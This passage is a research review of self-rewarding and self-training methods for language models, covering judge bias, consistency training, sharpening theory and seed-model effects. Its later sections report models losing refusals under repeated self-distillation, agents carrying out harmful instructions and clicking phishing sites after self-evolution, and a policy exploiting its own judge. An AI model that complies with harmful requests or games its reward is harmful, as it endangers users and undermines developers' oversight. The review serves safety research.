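| Win rate, ordinary self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Human agreement, ordinary self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Human agreement, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The assistant had a win rate of 22.9% before this training. The judging examples added about 2.5 points, ordinary self-rewarding with length control added about 10, and the judge training added about 4. Answers stayed about the same length. The judge training made less difference on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, where Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

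The model's agreement with people peaked in the second round and had returned to its starting level by the fourth. The researchers suggest that the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. They had also stopped training the judge after the second round, and its biases had grown by then. When two evaluations gave different scores, the model at first preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after a round of training it did so 98% of the time. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The model also increasingly favoured whichever evaluation came first, and the researchers blame this for the lack of further progress in the third round.

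The judge's agreement with GPT-4 does not clearly explain the higher win rate either. The researchers had each judge pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original assistant, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two. By the fourth round, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 64.5% of the time and with the ordinary self-rewarding judge 64.4%. On pairs that GPT-4 had labelled beforehand, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with the labels 57.4% of the time and the self-rewarding judge 53.0%, but the original assistant had already reached 56.0%.

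### Checking whether rankings agree

Many preference pairs contain two answers of similar quality, so the label is close to random. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO treats these labels as more certain than they are. It compares the current model's ranking of the answers with the ranking from the previous round's model. If the two rankings differ, training should rely less on them.

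Wang and colleagues worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, which were poor at judging from written instructions. They instead used the reward implied by DPO, meaning how much more likely an answer has become since before training. For each prompt, the current and previous models each rank five answers. The consistency rate C is the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then minimizes

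$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term uses the same pair with the labels swapped. Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, but the combined loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring y_w equals C. The reward gap at that point is about 1 for C = 0.73 and about 2.4 for C = 0.92.

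Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of science, social reasoning and maths questions with fixed correct answers. They ran five rounds, more than most experiments of this kind. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3. The ordinary self-rewarding runs also used the DPO-implied reward, so they differ from the original method.

| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
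|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

The Llama 3 model was probably Meta's RLHF-trained assistant, since it scored 78% on GSM8K before any of this training. Five rounds of ordinary self-rewarding reduced that score to 59%. CREAM prevented this drop, though its average score stopped improving after the third round.

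CREAM helped a weaker Llama 2 model less. Two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding lowered the model's average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it slightly, to 50.5%. A more accurate judge helped this model much more than a more consistent one did, since an external reward model with access to the correct answers raised its accuracy to 59.4%.

It is not clear why CREAM works. C is a single number for the whole round, so the method does not identify which pairs are doubtful and instead makes training less confident about all of them. A constant chosen by hand could also do this, but for Llama 3 it gave 81.3% after two rounds, compared with CREAM's 83.4%. Wang and colleagues report an initial consistency rate of 0.39, which they call acceptable. If they trained with that rate, the formula gave more weight to the swapped labels than to the original ones, and accuracy still rose.

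Zhou and colleagues compared a model's verdicts as a prompted judge with the same model's DPO-implied reward. During ordinary self-rewarding, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly as often as if they were unrelated. They disagreed nearly as often on pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on. The DPO reward usually matches the training labels, so the updated prompted judge probably disagreed with many of the labels the earlier judge had given.

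The method penalizes the model when the two internal judges assign different probabilities and at least one is confident. It trains on a preference pair only if both judges choose the same answer. To reduce other biases, it averages the prompted judge's verdicts over two wordings and both answer orders, and adds a correction for length in later rounds.

Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B that had not been through RLHF, the new method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds. Ordinary self-rewarding left the win rate almost unchanged. With Mistral's own instruction-tuned assistant as the seed, the new method raised the win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%. It also outperformed the fixed public reward model described in the previous section, which raised the fine-tuned Mistral's win rate to 15.9%. A model's own judging can therefore work better for training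 than a good external reward model, at least when GPT-4 judges the results.

Consistency training accounts for only part of this gain. The fine-tuned Mistral had a win rate of 18.5% before the third round. It reached 24.9% with the full method, 22.7% without the penalty for disagreement, and 23.4% without the length correction. Each change seems to have contributed a little.

### Judging one step at a time

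In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model judges each step of a maths solution separately. At each point, it writes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs. The step with the most wins and the one with the fewest become a preference pair for DPO, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the search goes back one step.

Suppose the problem is to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. One possible next step is x − 2 = 4, and another is 3x − 2 = 12, which fails to multiply the 2 by 3. A judge scoring a whole solution might miss this mistake if the rest is tidy. The mistake is much easier to see when the judge only compares the two steps.

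The initial judging data came from outside the self-rewarding loop. The researchers trained a reward model on PRM800K, a public collection of human ratings of individual solution steps. They used it to find good and bad steps, then had OpenAI's o1 compare the steps and explain its choices. They kept only comparisons that agreed with the reward model and stayed the same when the order of the steps was reversed. This produced 4,679 examples, most of which they used for training. They also used o1 to divide 28,889 worked solutions into steps. The seed models were base versions of Qwen2.5-Math fine-tuned on this data. They had not been through RLHF, but they had learned indirectly from human ratings.

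Over three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, compared with a rise from 51.9% to 53.1% under ordinary self-rewarding. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, but fell from 57.1% to 55.8% under ordinary self-rewarding.

These averages depend heavily on two small sets of competition problems, one of 30 and one of 40. The larger model solved only eight more of these problems after the three rounds, but those eight account for about four-fifths of its average gain. The smaller model's improvement from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH, a much larger set, is more convincing.

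The judge's accuracy hardly changed over the three rounds. Initial training had raised the smaller model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after the three rounds it was 92.2%. The larger model's accuracy was 95.6% both before and after the rounds. The researchers suggest that judging improved in the last round as the models became better at maths, but the rise amounts to one or two of the 500 test examples. They also made the test labels with the same reward model and o1, so the result does not show whether people would agree with the judge.

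Some length bias may also remain. On MATH, the larger model's solutions went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the average step grew by more than 50%, so the total length stayed about the same. The judge may have preferred longer steps because they made more progress towards the answer. If steps kept getting longer, each judgement would cover more of the solution, and the method would lose some of the advantage of checking small steps.

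### Which gains people have confirmed

Both *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and Zhou and colleagues measure their main gains using GPT-4's preferences. Because GPT-4 is a different model, it may catch mistakes that a self-judge repeats, but both may also be biased toward the same styles. Adjusting for length removes only one such bias.

The accuracy gains in CREAM and process-based self-rewarding are better evidence in this respect because the questions have fixed correct answers. However, these gains don't show whether people would find the models' advice more useful or less harmful.

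There is little direct human evidence that the judge stays accurate. In the original self-rewarding experiment, three of the researchers preferred the later models' answers in a small blind test. Meta-Rewarding tests the judge against human rankings of answers from Open Assistant, and the judge shows no lasting improvement by the fourth round. New human comparisons of the model's own answers in each round would better test whether the judge is still accurate on the material it grades.

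Consistency cannot replace that test, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. In the missing-person example, the judge would be perfectly consistent while ranking the myth above the correct advice in every round. Training also makes successive judges agree, since each new model learns from the previous one's rankings. In CREAM's second round, the consistency rate reached 0.92, while accuracy at choosing the better of two answers stayed at or below 70%.

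The process-based study found a similar gap when GPT-4o scored whole maths solutions. Its scores were consistent 72% of the time but agreed with human evaluation only 32% of the time. When it compared individual steps, consistency was 84% and agreement with human evaluation was 88%. A judge choosing between two steps is more likely to be right by chance, so the two tasks are not equally difficult, but the scoring result shows that a judge can be fairly consistent and still often inaccurate.

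Agreement between judges is more informative when they make different mistakes. On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that labels on which the prompted judge and the DPO reward agreed were more accurate than either judge's labels overall. Wang and colleagues tried using an external reward model as CREAM's second judge instead of the previous round's model. After one round, this raised the weaker Llama 2 model's average accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made almost no difference for Llama 3.

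## How much the result depends on the starting model

Self-judging has helped some seed models much more than others. If enough rounds of training could make up for a poor seed, developers could spend less on the human labels used to build it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* supports this possibility with a proof that the initial model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the proof concerns how confident the model becomes in its own answers, and a seed can be poor in other ways.

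### What the theory proves

The theory replaces the prompted judge with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to an answer. Training therefore favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Each round uses pairs of the model's own answers and a loss similar to DPO's, with the model from the start of the round as the reference model.

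A single number, the policy condition number, describes how suitable a model is for this training:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here y\*_t(x) is the model's most probable answer to prompt x. If that answer has a probability of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the inverses are 2 and 10, and κ is their average, 6. A model that gave its top answer a probability of 1 on every prompt would have a κ of 1. For language models writing long answers, κ is far higher. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion.

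One round may do little for a seed with a large κ. The theory counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. In a deliberately hard case, no method trained on n samples can push the share of failures below roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where Π is the set of models that training can choose from. Four times as many samples only halve this bound. If κ₀ log|Π| is about as large as n, a substantial share of prompts fail whatever the algorithm.

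The main theorem covers T rounds with n samples in each. It says that the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad\text{where}\quad B=c^{-1/2}+\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The seed's condition number appears only in the second term of B, and that term shrinks exponentially as T grows. The claim that a poor seed model stops mattering is based on this.

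The proof makes assumptions about every round through the constants c and γ. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model, from the seed to the last, gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and it must be above zero. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up, so near-ties weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that training could produce the model that is ideal under its objective.

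Under these assumptions, extra rounds can at most halve the bound, leaving aside the constants and logarithms that the theorem omits. Because c covers the seed too, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the fading term is never larger than the constant term. If n is 10,000, c is 0.01 and κ₀ is 100, its largest possible value, then B is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. This gives only modest support to the paper's conclusion that iteration turns a seemingly hopeless task into a well-behaved one.

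### Why confidence fades in but the ranking stays

Neither bound depends on whether the favourite answer is correct or whether people would like it. To see why this matters, suppose that training finds the exact optimum each round. With log-probability as the reward, the formula for the ideal RLHF policy becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_t\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t}{\beta}\right)=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

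Each round therefore raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β (squaring it when β = 1) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks for help with a condolence note, and the seed has three possible answers.

| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal letter | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Short, warm note | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Poem | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
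| κ for this prompt | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

This example applies the paper's objective, but the calculation isn't in the paper. Here β is the strength of the penalty, as in the paper's appendix. The main text instead multiplies the penalty by 1/β, which would make the power 1 + β. The two versions give the same result when β = 1.

By the theory's measure, the seed's weakness is almost gone after three rounds. But if people prefer the short note, the loop has reduced the probability of the response they prefer from 30% to under 2%. Raising probabilities to the same positive power can't change their order, so more rounds would further reduce the seed's uncertainty but never change its ranking, whether or not people agree with it.

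Real training is less exact, and a change made for one prompt can affect others. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested how often the initial preference survives. They studied rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers, and excluded general self-rewarding methods like Yuan and colleagues'. For majority voting, which rewards an answer if it matches the most common one in a sample, they proved that the model converges on whichever answer was most common at the start. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is much of the conclusion, but they also checked this in training runs.

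They then trained a small base model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 25 maths problems, one problem at a time, with a reward for confident solutions. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Where the gains come from

Training on confidence can correct some answers even though it adds no information about which ones are right. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain such gains as sharpening. On their account, a model can contain "hidden knowledge" that it has difficulty using when it writes. Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can be extremely hard, because the model writes one token at a time.

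Suppose a model begins 60% of its solutions to an equation by expanding the brackets and 40% by factorizing. After expanding, it is equally likely to finish in any of three ways, so each of those solutions has a probability of 20%. After factorizing, it always finishes the same way, so that solution has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next step, starts by expanding and so misses the most likely solution. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises that solution to 57%. Greedy decoding then starts by factorizing and finds it, even though the ranking of the solutions hasn't changed.

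The two corrections in He and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. The model's greedy answers were wrong at first, but the sampled solution with the highest confidence was usually right.

Sharpening improves answers only if the model's most probable answers tend to be good. To test this, Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per question from seven models, most of them already instruction-tuned, and selected the answer with the highest log-probability. For every combination of model and task they examined, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. On each set of maths, logic or science questions, the selected answers were more accurate than those from greedy decoding for at least one model.

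For some models, sampling more answers made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B was poor at some tasks, and its probabilities gave little guidance about which answers were right. GPT-3.5 did worse on school maths because the selected answers were short and skipped useful working. Short answers have fewer token probabilities to multiply, which makes them more probable. Averaging confidence over the tokens removes this advantage and generally gave larger improvements. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) points out that averaging can let high certainty in some parts of a solution hide uncertainty elsewhere, so a wrong answer can still score higher than a right one.

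Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the selected answers. Compared with its original greedy answers, Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by about 19% on the MATH benchmark but by only about 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The seed also limits what the loop can find. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples a sharpening method needs grows with the average inverse probability that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* calls κ₀. Yuan and colleagues drew four samples for each prompt. If the seed gives a particular answer 1% of the time, four samples have only about a 4% chance of including it. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can need far fewer samples in some settings, but the ordinary self-rewarding loop does not explore in this way.

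Gains can also spread between problems. He et al. trained Qwen3 1.7B on 32 problems for which almost all of its initial majority answers were wrong. The model learned to repeat those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of competition problems improved. They suggest that sharpening still helps on unseen problems where the model's confidence is a good guide. A higher test score therefore does not show that the training labels were correct.

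### Whether a model judges better than it writes

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judging could add before any training took place. They define the generation-verification gap of a model f as

$$\text{gap}(f)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_f)]\big)-J(f)$$

J(f) is the average quality of the model's answers, and the first term is their average quality after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own scores. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, but 55% of the answers that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. If the gap is zero, the model's scores select answers no better than chance, so they give the loop no useful training signal.

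The team used base models to avoid the effects of later training. Each model wrote 128 answers per prompt and judged them, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows results for Qwen 2 models on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, and on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. For Natural Questions, the table gives the larger of the gaps from two filtering thresholds.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
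|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions: gap, in points | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap, in points | 0.04 | −0.07 | 17.0 |

The models had almost no gap on factual questions, probably because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. A larger model knew more answers but was hardly better at spotting its own mistakes. This may help explain why Yuan and colleagues' loop did not improve factual recall, on which their model's score fell.

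On Sudoku, only the largest models could judge their own answers well enough to benefit, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model from about 9% to 26%, while the smaller models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to follow even explicit instructions for checking.

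On school and competition maths, small models, including Llama 2 7B, had no positive gap with nearly any judging method. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they explained their reasoning before giving a score. With some judging methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute. A seed model therefore needs some ability to judge before the first round, and much of that ability seems to come from pretraining.

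Song and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers. The gap grew when the judge was stronger and shrank when the model writing the answers was stronger, since its mistakes were harder to spot. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a weak Mistral seed improved more with a good outside judge than with ordinary self-rewarding training.

The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of training. On GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen 1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, about as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. When the models judged by the probability of the word "Correct" instead of writing out an assessment, one round was enough to close it.

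Some of the improvement had little to do with judging. The two smaller models gained more accuracy in the first round than their gap could explain, because training also taught them to put answers in the format the test required. The chance of finding at least one correct answer in a large sample fell over the rounds. The models had probably rated some rare correct answers as wrong, so training eliminated them, which would leave later rounds fewer correct answers to learn from.

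### What changes when the judge has instructions

A prompted judge can rank answers differently from the probabilities used to write them. It uses the same weights, but its input includes the finished answer and instructions about what makes an answer good. In the condolence example, suppose the judge scores the short note one point above the other two answers. With exact optimization at β = 1, the note's share rises from 30% to 54%, 76% and 90% over three rounds. The loop can therefore replace the seed's most likely answer with a different one, which is impossible when log-probability is the reward.

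The theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* does not apply directly to a system like Yuan and colleagues', because the theorem's exponential rate depends on using log-probability as the reward. Huang and colleagues say that a prompted judge fits their broader definition of sharpening, but their theorems and experiments do not cover prompted judges.

The limits on information do carry over. A prompted judge can't choose an answer the model never samples, and it can't correct a mistake that it also makes when judging. The loop still gets its ranking from the seed, but it is now the ranking the seed gives when it follows the scoring instructions, so better instructions can improve it without changing the seed. The ranking can also change from round to round, so a judge that starts out good may not stay good. In Meta-Rewarding, for example, the judge began giving almost everything high scores.

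He and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Two Qwen3 base models learned more when they were prompted to check their own solutions, with their verdicts serving as the reward, than when they were rewarded for confidence. The accuracy of these verdicts fell around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit the judge, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The researchers class this as an external reward because arithmetic has an objective answer. But the model itself gave the verdicts, so the method is closer to self-rewarding than that label suggests.

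The seed model made a large difference in this experiment. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The instruction-tuned version started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final score, and rose above 80%. Its earlier training as an assistant made it a more reliable judge as well as a better puzzle solver. Countdown solutions are unusually easy to check, though, so the result may not extend to advice or essays.

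### Experiments that change the seed

He et al. also compared seed models from different stages of training. They trained each on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority votes as the reward, and tracked how often the rewards matched the correct answers.

| Seed | What happened to reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base model | Nearly zero by step 200 |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | Stayed above 80% |
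| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Collapsed by step 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned as an assistant | Collapsed later |

The fine-tuned models lasted longer in both families, even though self-training gave them no new correct answers. In a faster version of the test, which covered seven models from three families, reward accuracy fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Different training settings changed how soon this happened, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Seven models are a small sample, but the results suggest that how long self-training works depends heavily on what the seed model has already learned.

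*No Free Lunch* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that confidence rewards significantly improved several Qwen base models but tended to make instruction-tuned models worse. It attributes the difference to the base models' higher entropy. Their next-token choices are more spread out, which leaves more uncertainty for training to remove. He and colleagues doubt that entropy is the main cause, because their base models had higher entropy and still collapsed sooner.

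The two findings are compatible if base models improve quickly at first and deteriorate later. A base model can gain more from learning how to present an answer. A finished assistant has already learned this, so further training may only reduce its useful uncertainty. The studies also used different rewards and kinds of further training, so neither shows what RLHF alone does to a seed model.

There is less evidence from loops with prompted judges. Both Mistral seeds that Zhou and colleagues trained with their consistency method improved a lot, but the instruction-tuned assistant's lead in win rate only narrowed from 11.3 points to 10.1 over three rounds. If the seed's influence on answer quality faded exponentially, the lead would probably have shrunk more. In the original experiment, the seed made without judging examples fell further behind in the second round.

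## Whether safe behaviour survives repeated self-training

The seed comparisons above measured correct answers and win rates. A seed model that is already a finished assistant has also learned to refuse harmful requests, and self-training can remove those refusals without changing maths scores or win rates. The clearest demonstration comes from self-distillation, in which a model learns to answer as it would with extra text in its prompt. Self-distillation involves no scores, so it is not self-rewarding training, but in both methods each updated model produces the next training data.

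### A harmless cue, repeated

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two released 14-billion-parameter assistants, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both assistants at first refused the requests or answered them safely.

Let x be one of these requests and f a short cue, such as the single word "Excellent". One model plays two parts. As the teacher it sees the cue, and as the student it does not. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, by minimizing

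$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where y is an answer and the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update. In the off-policy version, shown here, the teacher writes the answer. In the on-policy version the student writes it, the teacher only supplies target probabilities, and the two distributions swap places in the formula. After every update, the new model becomes both teacher and student for the next request.

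The researchers tried three cues. Two of them, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", contain no instruction about how to treat the request, and adding either one to the original models' prompts left compliance about the same or lowered it. The third, "Do not help with my request", was a control that should strengthen refusals.

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. None of the test questions was among the 20 training requests. Qwen3 needed six passes through those requests (120 updates) and Phi-4 needed four (80 updates). The owl cue raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with the owl cue. The control cue lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged. Scores on school maths and on following explicit instructions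 did not fall, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the rise in compliance.

A fixed word repeated after every request is an artificial kind of feedback, so the researchers also had Qwen3 8B play two user personas, an enthusiastic learner and someone who valued practical usefulness. They instructed both to accept refusals and never press for more, and both thanked the model for its clear stance after the first refusals. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

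The on-policy users had to be positive about whatever the model wrote, so they praised it for complying once it began to. Their praise could explain some of the later rise, but not how it began. It also can't explain the results with off-policy users, who stated only a general preference, such as for clear explanations, before the model had answered.

The effect grew with model size. In six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, off-policy training with "Excellent" made the smallest slightly more likely to refuse, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Smaller models complied more to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that larger models also adjust more to text in their prompts, so the same cue gives the student a stronger signal to copy. They tested only these two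 model families and no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

### What the controls rule out

When the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the 20 safe answers, compliance fell slightly. When they kept the cue but froze the original model as the teacher, compliance did not rise. So neither the answers nor the cue was enough to cause the damage, which depended on the teacher changing along with the student. Freezing the judge had a similar effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with corrupted scores.

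The choice of requests also mattered. Randomly generated harmless requests did not produce the effect in early trials, though the researchers later found some that did. They also mixed random harmless requests with harmful ones, keeping the total at 20 requests. The table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent".

| Harmful requests out of 20 | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
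|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Diluting the harmful requests gave little protection, except in one case where the model became safer than before. Each of these cells comes from a single training run, and the learning rates differ between them, so the differences between rows are less reliable than the overall pattern. A developer could easily have a mixture like this, because logs of real conversations contain some harmful requests followed by refusals.

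The headline figures come from the worst pass found, not a typical one. The researchers checked each run after every pass, excluded any model that gave unusable answers more than 5% of the time, and reported the pass with the highest combined score on the two safety tests. This is a reasonable way to show how severe the failure can get, but a developer who stopped at another pass would probably have seen less of it.

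Compliance is also a looser measure than harmfulness. When Qwen3 trained off-policy on the specially chosen harmless requests, its SORRY-Bench compliance reached 83%, while its average harmfulness on StrongREJECT was 24%. Many of the answers evidently complied without giving much help.

The direction of the change depends on the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers used distillation to make models safer, including Meta's safety training for Llama 2. In those cases the extra text was an instruction to behave safely, much like the control cue here.

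### Why the first few words matter

Qi and colleagues (2025), whom Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, argue that safety training is shallow because it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal usually begins with words such as "I can't help with that", and a model that has written those words will almost certainly go on to refuse. If it has written "Here is a plan" instead, it will probably go on to give one. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer remains in the model, and whether the model refuses depends largely on how the answer begins.

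Small changes in the probabilities of those first tokens can build up quickly. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and a cue multiplies the odds of any other opening by 1.5. In each round, the student learns to match the shifted odds exactly. The table gives the share of answers that would open without a refusal.

| | Start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
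| Teacher updated each round | 1% | 7% | 37% | 82% |
| Original model kept as teacher | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A student trained on a frozen teacher stops changing once it matches the teacher's slightly altered behaviour. If the teacher is updated as the student learns, the cue shifts the student's behaviour further each time. Nothing in the training then keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the same is true of a self-rewarding loop that resets its reference model each round. A cue that multiplied the odds by less than 1 would drive them towards zero, which may be why "Do not help with my request" did no harm.

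Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the original and trained models token by token, and found that the difference grew over training and was concentrated at the start of the answer. This fits the explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis. The invented numbers leave out that, in the real experiment, the harmless cues did not make the original models any more compliant, so a constant push towards compliance cannot fully explain the result. Perhaps the cue at first only shifted probability between ways of refusing, some of which were less stable than others. Nobody has yet worked out which cues will have this effect.

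### From compliance to nonsense

When the self-distillation went on long enough, the models stopped making sense and, for example, echoed the cue instead of answering. This is model collapse, the deterioration that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 in models trained repeatedly on generated data. Collapse is much easier to spot than the loss of refusals because it affects all of the model's output, while a model that has lost its refusals may write as well as ever until someone makes a harmful request. In these runs the refusals went first, so a developer who relied on worsening writing as a warning would have noticed the loss too late.

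Training on generated text can also make a model more or less offensive without breaking it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) had models complete sentences from a large collection of web text and then learn from the completions. Toxicity and repetition could both amplify. Models that chose their words by random sampling were much more stable than those that used beam search, which looks for highly probable text. With beam search, toxicity fell over time, because the completions were less toxic than the original data from the start and training exaggerated the difference. A self-rewarding loop samples its answers randomly but then trains on the highest-scoring ones, so it may not be as stable as plain sampling.

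### When a model sets its own tasks

Refusals can also weaken in systems that practise on tasks they have invented. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models before and after self-training. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between proposing coding problems and solving them. Another, AgentGen, trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on planning tasks in model-generated environments. Safety scores fell in every model tested from these two systems.

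The team then ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The safety scores fell gradually. A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks it has recently failed. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites.

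These results cover more kinds of self-training than the self-distillation experiment does, but they are harder to interpret. Absolute-Zero started from base models, so the decline there is not simply a loss of trained refusals. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also weaken refusals. The decline might therefore come from further training in general, since there was no comparison model trained for equally long on tasks from people.

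### When a model judges its own safety

Self-scoring could make the problem better or worse, depending on which answers the judge scores highly. Under the original five-point instructions, a plain refusal would get few points. If a harmful request gets into the prompt pool and the seed complies with it 5% of the time, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of four sampled answers complies. A judge that applied the instructions literally would score that answer above the refusals, and DPO would train the model to comply more often. A judge with strong safety training might give the refusals full marks. Yuan and colleagues did not test which happens.

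In some later methods, the judge assesses safety directly. In *SDGO* (2025), the model labels both the request and its own answer as harmful or safe. It receives a reward of −1 if it recognizes a request as harmful but answers harmfully anyway, and 1 if it refuses appropriately. This uses the gap between what the model recognizes and what it does, and needs no new human labels. *STAIR* (2025) adopts the original experiment's self-rewarding mechanism and adds a safety score alongside the helpfulness score. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) reports that its self-rewarded model beat the alternatives most clearly on two sets of harmlessness prompts when GPT-4 compared the answers.

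The most detailed results over several rounds come from medicine. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) ran five cycles of training on four small models, each already an assistant or built on one. They used about 18,000 public medical prompts, labelled from 0 for harmless to 3 for severely harmful. The model answered each prompt, then judged whether its answer accepted the request, responded with caution or refused. The harm label determined which response was right. The researchers trained first on single answers marked good or bad, then used DPO on pairs, and kept whichever version did better on a validation set. GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers as an outside check.

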